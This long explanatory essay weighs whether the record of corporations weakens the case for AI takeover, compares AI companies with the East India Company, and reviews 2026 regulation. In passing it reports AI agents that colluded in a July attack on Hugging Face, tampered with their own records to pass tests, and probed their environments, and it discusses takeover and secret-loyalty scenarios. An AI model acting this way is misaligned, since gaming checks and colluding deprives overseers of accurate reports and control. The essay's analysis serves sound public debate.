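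So a ruler with no economic need for his people may still look after them. But Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare according to the threats they see to their own survival. When Qaboos took power in 1970, he faced a rebellion in the province of Dhofar, which gave him good reason to win people over. A ruler with automated surveillance and loyal armed robots might see no such threat.

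Pensioners' votes count because officials, judges and soldiers accept election results, and because younger workers expect to grow old themselves. Every welfare state so far has relied on people to carry out its laws, so we can't tell from their history whether voting would still protect citizens after AI replaced those people. A constitution might hold because everyone in power was used to obeying it, but relying on that habit alone would be a bad idea.

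Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many important decisions AI systems make in companies and governments, requiring human oversight of the critical ones, and taxing AI revenue to support human work. They see limits on AI mainly as stopgaps, because a country that accepts limits may fall behind one that does not. They also want faster and more representative democratic procedures, but admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

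The order in which governments automate may matter more than how much they automate. A state that replaced its tax clerks with AI but kept human judges, soldiers and election officials would still depend on people who could refuse an unlawful order. If it automated its army and police first, citizens could lose that protection while most of them still had jobs.

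## Does the record of corporations weaken the case for AI takeover?

Companies have done things beyond the power of any individual for more than four hundred years, and none has wiped out humanity or taken lasting control of it. The researcher Katja Grace thinks this exposes a gap in the usual argument that advanced AI might do so. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out that argument in three premises and then puts "corporation" where it had "AI system". (X-risk is short for existential risk, meaning human extinction or a disaster about as bad.)

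### The argument with one word changed

| Premise | AI systems | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| They pursue goals | People will probably build superhuman AI systems that pursue goals, because such systems are useful | People want companies that pursue goals, for the same reason |
| The goals are bad | Achieving them would probably leave a world about as bad as an empty one | Nobody knows how to give a company exactly the goals that people have |
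| They can win | They could take control of the future, suddenly or by gathering power | Companies can gather more power than individuals |

The premise about bad goals depends on the claims that people cannot tell a machine precisely what they value and that almost any other goal gives it a reason to seek money, energy and control. For example, an AI system told only to maximise a company's revenue might serve the company well until the system was strong enough to pursue revenue in ways that plainly harmed everyone else.

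A few details of the argument, such as those about machine learning, do not apply to companies, but Grace does not think they matter much. If the rest of the argument is sound, companies should be leading us to extinction. She observes that companies do have goals that differ from ours and seek power. But their goals overlap with ours enough that many people are glad companies exist, and people can more or less control the problems companies cause.

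This is an objection to the form of the argument. Suppose an engineer says that a bridge will fall down within a year because it is made of steel and steel rusts. The same reasoning would apply equally to steel bridges that have stood for a century, so it is incomplete. The bridge may still be about to fall, perhaps because nobody has painted it since 1970, but then the engineer should give that as the reason, and somebody should check the paint.

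Grace accepts that there may be good reasons why companies have not destroyed the world. They are made of people, who can rein them in, and they may not be clever enough or pursue their goals consistently enough. Anyone who gives one of these reasons has to add it to the argument about AI and show that AI systems will differ from companies in that respect. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

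### Which premise fails for companies?

Perhaps companies don't pursue their goals hard enough to be dangerous. Grace imagines a range of thermostats. A simple one switches the heating on and off, and a better one also opens and closes the windows. The most extreme one tries so hard to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit that it pays for research, influences the culture and builds a mining empire. Companies are somewhere in between. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, points out that an executive may pass up a profit for fear of prosecution, and that some companies facing competition behave as if their executives were lazy.

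Grace thinks AI systems may turn out much the same. One might run Walmart as a good manager would, with plans and forecasts, but never consider manipulating everybody's brains to increase sales. Customers would have reason to prefer such a system, because one that pursues its instructions to extremes is dangerous to anyone who cannot state exactly what they want. For a similar reason, employers often prefer staff who follow rules.

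Defenders of the standard argument reply that the danger comes from the difficulty of the task. An AI system can drive a car across town without inventing anything, but to do something that all of humanity has failed to do, it must find new methods, and many of these will involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes tasks harder. A political party might win an election with a fairly modest AI system that places advertisements, but it will need a better one once its opponent has one too.

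The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives this reply some support, since many of the agents had impossible tasks and looked for a way around them. But they were only trying to get a passing score, which is a much narrower goal than controlling everything.

Companies' goals may also not be so bad, because the people who carry them out have to live with the results. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI system that is told to make paperclips and eventually uses up the world's resources doing so. Arbital observes that even tobacco companies are made up entirely of people who might object to being turned into paperclips.

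Unlike corporations, AI systems have no people inside them, but they could learn human values from examples. Grace compares this with learning to draw faces. A child drawing from memory may leave out the nose, but a program trained on many photographs almost never does. She suspects that fears of an AI system missing some essential value, such as our dislike of boredom, date from a time when people expected to list human values by hand.

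The usual answer is that a system can be right in nearly every ordinary case and badly wrong in a few. If people reward it whenever their sensors show that all is well, it may learn to tamper with the sensors. A slightly inaccurate face does no harm, but this sort of error gets worse as the system becomes more capable. The July agents tampered with their own records, which is a small example of the same problem.

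Most defenders of the standard argument think its premise about power doesn't hold for companies. A company employs only a small part of humanity, its staff only partly share its goals, and the more people it hires, the harder they are to coordinate, so it has no obvious way to become stronger than everyone else put together. AI developers, by contrast, have reasons to keep building more capable systems. The first system to surpass the best human may not be a great threat, but the argument requires only that some later system be strong enough to be one.

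This assumes that people's defences will not keep up, but they may improve with experience and help from other AI systems. A modern soldier is far more dangerous than a swordsman, but no single soldier can take over a country. He needs others to join him, and coups often fail because the plotters cannot trust each other. The risk of an AI takeover therefore depends heavily on whether AI systems would join forces, as about 700 of OpenAI's agents did in July.

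### Governments belong in the sample

Judging large organisations by companies alone is also odd, because governments are stronger and have done worse. People who had never formed a group bigger than a family, and were deciding whether to, should hear about governments as well as Walmart. Governments built the nuclear arsenals, and some have ruined the lives of millions of their own subjects. No government has ruled everyone or lasted for ever, but new technology might make either easier.

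Companies may also have a better record because governments restrain them. No government would let a company keep nuclear weapons, though some companies might well do so if they could. The East India Company had to bargain with ministers in London, but in Bengal, where nobody was strong enough to stop it, it kept taxing people during a famine.

Governments have not ended humanity either, so including them does not fix the original argument, but it does make the record less comforting. If humanity has survived companies because something stronger restrained them, it will survive AI systems for the same reason only if something can restrain the strongest of those systems.

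Rivals restrain companies too. In his talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*, the novelist Charles Stross says that companies on the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, typically lasted 60 years in the 1950s but less than 20 by 2017. So companies do not keep gathering power until they control everything. But Stross attributes the change largely to companies buying each other, in which case much of the power has passed to the buyer.

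### What many people can do together

Whether companies are "clever enough" depends on the work. Arbital gives the example of Boeing, which can probably design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone, because thousands of people can work on different parts. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than let its strongest player play.

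In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game against "the World", a large crowd who voted on their moves over the internet, and won. Crowds have since done somewhat better. TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess*, reported that a crowd drew with Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, in 2025. The crowd had help from "mentor advisors", according to The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025). A year earlier Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, had beaten about 70,000 people, according to Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*. Carlsen had also beaten a Norwegian crowd in 2014, and drawn with one in 2002, when he was 11. A draw with the best player in the world is impressive, but a crowd that needs 143,000 people to achieve it is hardly superhuman.

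A simple model explains why numbers help so little here. Suppose each person suggests one idea, and the team uses the best. The ideas score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of them fall between 90 and 110. If the scores follow a normal distribution and nobody influences anyone else, the best idea will on average score as follows:

| People | Average score of the best idea |
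|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 115 |
| 100 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 132 |
| 1,000,000 | 149 |

The first nine extra people add 15 points, and the last 999,000 add only 17. A single thinker whose ideas averaged 150 would do slightly better than the million. The model also overstates the team's advantage, because real people tend to have the same ideas and somebody has to recognise the best one. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that helped it win the game, but a commentator took the move for a mistake, and a committee would probably have rejected it.

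Speed has a similar limit. Say a project includes S days of work that people must do in sequence, because each step depends on the one before, and P days of work that n people can share equally. It takes

T = S + P/n

days. If S is 20 and P is 480, one person needs 500 days and 100 people need about 25. No number of people can finish in under 20. A machine that thought ten times as fast as a person would need 50 days alone, but 100 copies of it would finish in two and a half, because it would also get through the sequential work faster.

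In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom named these strengths. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence thinks better as well. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, is especially good at work that can be split into parallel tasks.

Of the kinds of superintelligence, companies come closest to the collective kind, but they do not qualify. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* gives Bostrom's definition, which requires such a system to far outperform every current cognitive system across many very general fields. An existing company cannot meet this definition because it is itself one of those current systems. AISafety.info, an introductory site, calls companies superintelligent only in a limited sense. They can design every part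 of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no company could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity.

One reader of AISafety.info disagreed, arguing that a clever enough organisation might make many ordinary minds work like one greater mind. Universities and scientific journals arguably do this to a small extent. But nobody knows how to organise a committee of ordinary people so that it has ideas like Einstein's.

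### How different are the AI systems of 2026?

Arbital lists several ways a superintelligent machine might differ from a company. It could think faster, copy itself, coordinate its copies perfectly, redesign its own mind and get so far ahead that it had no equals. It would also have no staff who might refuse to take part. Grace asked for these missing parts of the argument, and each can be roughly checked against the events of 2026.

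AI systems can already act without people who could refuse to take part. Arbital points out that if a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the company would get most of the benefit while the individuals who arranged it risked prison, so employees have selfish as well as moral reasons to refuse. AI agents don't have the fear of prison to deter them. Nearly all of OpenAI's agents that were active as the July attack accelerated joined in, whereas it is hard to imagine a company persuading almost everyone in an office to commit a burglary.

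AI agents can also work fast. A reader of *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cited a report in The Register about an attack on Taiwan in July 2026. Dream, an Israeli security firm, said AI agents broke into 85 government accounts in four days and took more than 2,500 personnel records. That reader warned that Dream might have a political interest in the story. Another reader thought the agents had used ordinary weaknesses, such as guessable passwords, and had only done faster what a human team could do. If so, the attack shows speed but no unusual quality of thought, and we can't tell how much faster the agents were without a human team attempting the same job.

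The people in charge of AI systems work at human speed. In September, OpenAI took hours to stop a training run that its monitor had flagged within minutes. That is quick for a company. British ministers took decades to get control of the East India Company, which moved slowly enough for them to succeed.

Developers can run as many copies of an AI agent as their computers can support, whereas Boeing cannot copy its best engineer. This helps greatly with work that can be divided. It helps less with work that needs one brilliant idea, because copies of a model tend to have similar ideas. In the model above, a thousand copies that all thought of the same thing would score 100, not 132. Copying becomes much more useful once a developer has an exceptional AI to copy, since a developer with one AI as brilliant as Einstein would soon have thousands.

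The July agents did not coordinate as perfectly as Arbital predicts. They had a manager and sometimes got in each other's way, so they resembled an office more than a single mind, although nobody had meant to organize them that way.

Present systems may fall furthest short of Arbital's machine in their ability to redesign their own minds. Companies are poor at this. Arbital notes that very few even use internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on how projects will turn out, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. AI systems can at least contribute to research on AI, as OpenAI's agents did when they searched for flaws in their own closed environments.

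If better AI systems speed up the research that produces still better ones, progress could accelerate sharply. However, Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. This is evidence that a runaway acceleration has not already begun, but it is weaker evidence against a slower acceleration, because a company could do three years' work in two without doubling its pace.

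The formula for shared work suggests why doubling might be hard. Suppose half of a research project's time is spent waiting for computers to finish training runs and experiments. Even if AI did all the other work instantly, the project would go only twice as fast. To go faster, researchers would need more computers or ways to learn from fewer experiments, and AI might eventually help with both.

Grace warned that a feedback loop can exist without being fast. Technology, for example, has helped to improve technology for centuries. This is a good point, and the Anthropic finding is the kind of measurement needed to judge a loop's speed. But it covers only one company up to the present, and a loop that is slow now could speed up as the systems improve.

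AI systems still have rivals. Arbital raises the concern that a project only two months ahead of the next one might leave the others far behind if its AI system thinks fast enough and can improve itself. No AI system has done this, and Schneier and Sanders describe Chinese developers giving away smaller, cheaper models, which makes it harder for any one developer to keep such advantages to itself. But rival AI systems can't restrain each other if they cooperate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on two different OpenAI models, yet they worked together.

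So the standard argument can answer part of Grace's challenge. AI agents already work without the people who might refuse to help a company do something terrible, and developers can copy the agents freely. There is much less evidence yet that they can outthink all of humanity or rapidly redesign themselves, and the prediction of catastrophe depends heavily on those abilities. The record of companies offers little comfort to anyone who expects those abilities soon, but more to anyone who expects AI systems to keep resembling large, fast organizations.

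### Companies as the misaligned machines

Others draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same comparison. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017), a BuzzFeed News essay, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI system that destroys civilisation and covers the Earth in strawberry fields so that it can pick as many strawberries as possible. Chiang used to wonder why a machine clever enough to do this would never consider whether it was a good idea. Then he realised that "we are already surrounded by machines that demonstrate a complete lack of insight", by which he meant corporations.

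He grants that the people who run companies can reflect on what they are doing. But in his view capitalism does not reward them for it, and teaches them to let the market decide what is good. He thinks technologists imagine a ruthless AI because they got ahead by being ruthless.

Stross made a similar case that December. He called companies "very old, very slow" AIs and dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain began letting people register a company for a fee. A company's stated purpose may be to make cars or beer, but it must bring in revenue to survive. It usually does so by selling its products. Sometimes it changes the world around it instead, as when carmakers lobby for laws that suit drivers better than tram passengers.

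Having people in charge of a company may not keep it under control, as the publisher Tim O'Reilly explains in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (2023). He points out that companies pay executives and board members in stock options, so the people who are supposed to restrain the company get rich when its share price rises. In AI terms, they have the same reward function as the machine. He cites Purdue Pharma, which marketed the opioid OxyContin as non-addictive and successfully lobbied regulators to limit the warnings to doctors. The company eventually faced consequences, but only after much of the damage had been done.

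O'Reilly's account weakens one reason for thinking companies safer than AI systems, which is that companies depend on people who can refuse to take part in harm. Employees might refuse to help with something that would kill them, but many will go along with harm to strangers if they are paid for it. Their ability to refuse therefore protects us best against disasters that would also hurt them.

If Chiang, Stross and O'Reilly are right about how much harm companies do, the corporate record is less reassuring than Grace suggests, although humanity has survived that harm.

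Critics say the comparison changes the subject. Arbital calls it "derailing" to argue that companies are the real danger without first showing that superintelligent machines are harmless or very unlikely. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made a similar complaint in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He agreed that companies and future AI systems could both pursue a goal while ignoring most of what people value. But a likeness between two things does not show that one of them is imaginary, just as the resemblance between fusion power stations and stars does not show that engineers can never build such a station.

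Alexander also objected to explaining a belief by the character of those who hold it. Hollywood celebrities often speak about global warming, but misconduct in Hollywood is not evidence about the climate. He argued, too, that the fear of superintelligent AI did not begin with Silicon Valley's billionaires. They took it up after Bostrom, at Oxford, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had developed it.

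Several of Alexander's readers defended Chiang, saying that he had written about capitalism and had used AI only as a way of looking at it. That is true of most of the essay, but he also dismissed the danger from AI. He wrote that the doomsayers' fears were probably genuine but did not show that the threat was real, and that nobody needed to worry about DeepMind, Google's AI research division. One of his reasons was that robots were a long way from being able to cook scrambled eggs in a stranger's kitchen, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need that kind of physical skill.

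The charge of changing the subject applies less to O'Reilly, because he thinks the two problems are connected. He expects AI systems to inherit the objectives of the companies that create, own and manage them. He therefore wants companies to have aims other than profit, and developers to train AI systems to balance several goals rather than pursue one. He also wants developers to register powerful models and submit to regular audits. These measures could help whether the danger comes from the company or the AI system.

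The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders try to separate problems with AI itself from problems with how companies use it. An AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or it could let managers give her five times as many patients and lay off her four colleagues. Better software will not determine which of these happens. Schneier and Sanders want companies to pay for the energy and environmental damage their AI causes, and governments to tax and redistribute the profits. They oppose slowing the technology down and think proposals for a pause miss the larger social problems.

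A reader of Schneier and Sanders objected that some abilities are dangerous whoever has them, such as making it cheap and easy to break into computers. This seems right, and it limits what better incentives can achieve. Schneier and Sanders praise Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built without having to make a profit. Such a developer would have no shareholders pressing it to replace doctors with AI, but it could still train a model that learned to cheat on its tests, and it would need to find out before the model did something worse.

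## Are AI companies the new chartered companies?

A developer could use its AI systems to gain power over other people even if those systems never cheated on a test or broke into anything. William Dalrymple and Gautam Mukunda worried about this when they compared technology companies with the East India Company in the summer of 2026.

In his New York Times essay of 28 August, Dalrymple argues that big technology firms control choke points in the world economy, spend heavily on politics, work closely with the military and have grown as rich as states. The essay covers technology firms in general, so some of its best evidence concerns satellites more than AI.

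Mukunda's column, published about two months earlier, is mainly about AI developers. As reprinted in The Star, it opens with a G7 summit where national leaders treated executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind "like peers". Mukunda thinks investors' valuations of AI companies make sense only if one of them ends up with a monopoly, which might make it the most powerful company in history. If none gets one, he expects them to compete for power with each other and with the state, which could be worse. He does not consider the possibility that investors have overpaid.

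### Power by power

Most of the East India Company's powers have no equivalent at the leading AI companies.

| Power | East India Company | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Army | About 200,000 men by 1803 | None, though they supply armed forces |
| Taxation | The taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa from 1765 | None; customers pay for what they use |
| Courts | Judges who could sentence people to death | Terms of use, and the right to close an account |
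| Coinage | Its own mints | None |
| Territory | Forts and towns at first, much of India by the 1850s | Offices and data centres, under local law |
| Monopoly by grant | English trade with India until 1813 and with China until 1833 | None beyond ordinary patents and copyrights |
| Seats in the legislature | Between 57 and 101 MPs who represented its interests | No comparable bloc; executives and investors fund campaigns |

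The army and the taxes mattered most, because each helped the Company keep the other. AI companies have a similar loop, in which they spend revenue on computers and use them to build better models that bring in more revenue. But their customers can stop paying, which Bengal's peasants could not. If Google closes someone's account, she may lose years of email, but she can sue in a court that Google does not run.

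American railroads may be a closer precedent than chartered companies. In *AI’s railroad to corruption*, Zuckerman fears that concentrating power in the largest AI firms will bring back the corrupted democracy of the late nineteenth-century Gilded Age. Railroads then received public land, and their owners bought influence over legislators. But because the railroads did not govern provinces, Congress did not have to take over any territory when it began to regulate them in 1887.

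The historian Joshua Ehrlich describes a resemblance missing from the table in his conversation with Rohan Venkat, *Joshua Ehrlich on the East India Company*. He argues that technology giants have committed themselves to the cause of knowledge by moving into science and education, long considered the business of states, and that this raises old questions. AI companies can gain influence this way without coercion, since schools that adopt AI tutors usually do so by choice.

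### Soldiers and suppliers

Dalrymple accepts that technology firms have no standing armies, but he thinks their military ties bring them closer to the Company. After Russian strikes destroyed communications networks in Ukraine in 2022, Ukrainian forces came to rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, to control drones and direct artillery. Mukunda adds that OpenAI has worked with the defence firm Anduril on countering enemy drones and signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

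In June 2025 the US Army commissioned OpenAI's chief product officer and the technology chiefs of Meta and Palantir as lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit. According to Common Dreams, Dalrymple thinks this puts them, in one way, ahead of their eighteenth-century counterparts. The example is weak because Robert Clive held a royal commission as a lieutenant-colonel when he recovered Calcutta, and because reserve officers take their orders from the army. The East India Company's soldiers, by contrast, swore their oath to the Company, not the Crown, as Mukunda points out.

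A supplier's power over an army comes mostly from its ability to refuse. Anthropic would not let its models run fully autonomous weapons, and in March 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The government generally reserves this label for firms linked to foreign adversaries. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that an appeals court refused to suspend the label in April but a federal judge paused it, and that the litigation was continuing in July. The dispute complicates Mukunda's argument, because some people who fear the power of AI companies will be glad that one of them refused a government's demand.

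### Who can close a choke point?

SpaceX, which also develops AI models, launched about three-quarters of everything people put into orbit in 2025, up from less than 10 per cent in 2014. Dalrymple compares this with the East India Company in the 1820s, which he says controlled about three-quarters of the tonnage moving between Europe and Asia. His figure for the East India Company is surprising, since other British merchants had been free to trade with India since 1813.

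A choke point gives a company power only if customers cannot avoid it and the company's government lets the company close it. The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025) describes technology firms as carving the world into digital colonies for the United States and China. On that view, the firms extend their home states' power rather than rival it.

The events of June 2026 fit this view better than Dalrymple's. On the afternoon of 12 June, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that no foreigner, inside or outside the United States, could use either model without an export licence. Anthropic disabled both models the same day, according to Gokkoyun (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

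NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a company working with the government had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. CNN identified the company as Amazon. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but complied, locking out even its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after private talks, and neither side explained what technical changes Anthropic had made. OpenAI, which was launching GPT-5.6 that month, agreed to a similar request to limit the model's first release to a few trusted partners.

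An export licence of this kind is closer to a royal charter than anything in the table. The government grants permission, can withdraw it, and negotiates in private over restoring it. The customers abroad who lost access had no part in those negotiations.

### What a company is worth

Dalrymple observes that Nvidia, which makes the chips used for most AI, has about 42,000 employees and a market value of over $5 trillion, roughly the gross domestic product (GDP) of Germany. However, market value is the price of all the company's shares at one moment and reflects the profits investors expect over many years, while GDP is the value of what a country produces in a single year.

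Comparing a company's market value with a country's GDP is like comparing one woman's £500,000 house with her neighbour's £50,000 salary and concluding that she is ten times as rich, when the neighbour may own a house too. A fairer comparison uses Nvidia's sales, which were about $216 billion in the year to January 2026, or about 4 per cent of Germany's yearly output of about $5 trillion. Even this overstates Nvidia's relative size, because GDP counts only the value added at each stage of production, while sales include what Nvidia pays its suppliers.

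Dalrymple correctly compares the East India Company's annual spending with the British government's annual spending. He writes in DT Next that by the end of the eighteenth century, the Company spent around £8.5 million a year in Britain, equal to about a quarter of the government's expenditure. The US federal government spends roughly $7 trillion a year, so an American company would need to spend about $1.75 trillion a year to match that share, far more than any AI company spends.

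Market value indicates how much savers could lose, which may affect how a government treats a company. The blog post *Reining in Corporate Power has Always Been Thus* (Joe is Wypoxic, 2026) quotes Dalrymple comparing the Company with Lehman Brothers, the bank whose collapse deepened the 2008 financial crisis. When Parliament rescued the Company in 1773, it also passed the Tea Act, which let the Company ship unsold tea directly to America and undercut the merchants there. That December, men in Boston threw some of the tea into the harbour.

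The colonists had been quarrelling with Parliament over taxes since the 1760s, so Dalrymple goes too far when he writes that this law lost Britain thirteen colonies. But he is right that ministers were trying to keep a company solvent and gave too little thought to who else would be harmed. A government whose citizens have their pensions in AI shares could make the same mistake.

### What the election money bought

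An MP who owned East India Company stock could vote on the Company's affairs, whereas AI companies have to persuade legislators or help candidates win elections. Dalrymple reports that the biggest technology firms spent $36 million lobbying the federal government in the first half of 2025 and had about one lobbyist for every two members of Congress.

In the November 2026 midterm elections, money from the AI industry funded both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light regulation and spent at least $54 million. Public First, funded partly by Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei, wanted stricter rules and spent more than $63 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won,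 compared with 10 of Public First's 17.

The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its most expensive failure was its support for the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024 (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). NDTV Profit puts the group's spending on her at more than $4.1 million, while *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) attributes $4.8 million to a closely linked group.

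Elon Musk spent far more, over $445 million. About half of it went to support Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race. Democrats also won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races, but it is hard to know how many seats the opposition changed, since the national mood favoured Democrats anyway.

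Money may have had more effect in a June primary, when Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI safety law, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. He lost, even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. But the winner had co-sponsored the same law. Mukunda acknowledges this but argues that every politician in America now knows the industry will spend millions against a candidate it dislikes. "Fear can do its work for you," he writes. He may be right, but the claim is hard to test, because there is no record of the bills that legislators were too afraid to introduce. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who led the work on two of the most sweeping state AI laws, both won seats in the House.

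### Could the leading company overpower a state?

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes how an AI company might gain the power of a state without first acquiring land or collecting taxes. Cotra expects governments to need AI to protect people from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Governments would use it to repair software, detect fraud and stop intelligent drones. Cotra writes that we might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude" if one company's AI became far better than everyone else's.

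For this to happen, AI would have to speed up AI research enormously, and the leading company would have to keep its lead throughout. All other AI systems and human institutions would have to be too weak to defend against that company's system. The company's executives would also need to control the system. They might do this by selling it to the police and the army while keeping it secretly loyal to themselves, or by keeping their best model in-house and using it to develop advanced weapons.

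Cotra accepts that the top companies are now close competitors, within a few months of each other. Her answer is that the same few months would mean much more if progress were faster. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and some measure of ability doubles at a steady rate. The leader's ability, divided by its rival's, is then

2^(3/d)

where d is the number of months that each doubling takes. If ability doubles once a year, the leader is 19 per cent ahead. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as able as its rival, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times.

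These figures assume that the rival stays three months behind. It might catch up by hiring the leader's staff, stealing the model or training its own on the leader's answers. A large advantage on some measure of ability also does not translate directly into military strength. AI research has not sped up in this way so far, since Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its pace.

Another objection is that AI companies depend physically on the states where they operate. A data centre has a fixed location, draws electricity from a grid and needs chips that other companies make. The government can send inspectors or soldiers there, whereas the East India Company's army was months away from Westminster. In June the Commerce Department took two models offline without sending anyone to a data centre.

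This objection is strong today, but it would weaken if a country's police and army depended on one company's AI, because the country's government would then be in Lord North's position. If the company instead kept its best model to itself, the government would not depend on the company and could still shut it down. But the government would have to find out in time what the company was doing, and a company could hide the design of a weapon more easily than it could hide a factory building one.

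Linch, a reader of Cotra's post, thought it much more likely that governments would partly or fully nationalise AI companies, with the executive branch controlling releases and what the systems are trained to value. Events a few weeks after the post make this plausible. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although the company had already launched it once without needing his approval. Linch added that nationalisation would also concentrate power, but in the government rather than the companies.

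Cotra suggests two laws. The first would require companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it, so that they could not keep the best models for themselves. This would make it hard to withhold dangerous models. Anthropic had held back earlier versions of Mythos from the general public because it judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous, and a duty to sell it to anyone would mean selling it to criminals too. Limiting sales to vetted buyers would be safer, but someone would have to choose them. The second law would require companies to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. Outsiders would have to verify compliance with both laws.

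### What governments can do now

A GZERO Media essay claims that no government can act fast enough to rein in the few companies able to build advanced AI. The June order is a clear counterexample, at least for the US government. But most of the powers governments had acquired by December 2026 work more slowly, and some are only promises.

| From | Measure | What it allows | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
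| January 2026 | California's frontier AI law | Fines of up to $1 million per violation if large developers fail to publish safety plans or report serious incidents | Yes |
| June 2026 | Executive order on early access | The government can ask to review new models for up to 30 days | No |
| June 2026 | Export licensing, as applied to Anthropic | The Commerce Department can deny foreigners access to a model | Yes |
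| August 2026 | Enforcement of the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models | The European Commission can demand information, test models, require their withdrawal and impose fines | Yes |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Six companies promise controls and audits | No |
| January 2027 | New York's frontier AI law | Duties similar to California's, with faster reporting of incidents | Yes |

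The European Commission can fine such a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in annual sales could owe $1.5 billion in Europe, 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. The company might treat the Californian fine as a business expense, though it would still have to publish its plans.

Federal policy has partly worked against the states. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), protects the industry from inconsistent and costly state laws. Dalrymple lists an order curbing state regulation among the benefits the industry got from its political donations. That suspicion is reasonable, though Trump may have favoured light regulation anyway, and a president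 cannot repeal a state law by executive order.

The industry also won a concession on early access. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that Trump's order of 2 June set the voluntary review period at 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued its directive to Anthropic. A concession on general rules therefore does not prevent the government from cutting a company off from its customers soon afterwards.

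On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026).

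The accord now has deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies had agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they also committed to minimum standards for their controls and would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance. However, the companies choose and pay the auditors, and there is no stated penalty for missing a deadline.

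Unlike the East India Company, AI companies have no charter that expires, so legislators who want to restrain them must pass a new law or use an existing one. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027 may try to do so. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, wants protection from "AI billionaires" to be a top priority, and Senator Ed Markey has promised many subpoenas.

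### If every system obeyed

Dalrymple and Mukunda describe people who gain power through AI. Their argument would hold even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Mukunda observes that everyone can become wealthier but not everyone can become more powerful, so executives who gain influence over governments leave voters with less influence. A company with perfectly obedient machines would not need to fear a rebellion like the one in 1857.

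The comparison is about people, so its weaknesses have little bearing on whether an AI system could escape its developer. Nvidia has no army and OpenAI cannot tax anyone, but neither fact helps an engineer whose model is hiding what it does. OpenAI's ability to stop a training run also does not protect people from the company's own actions.

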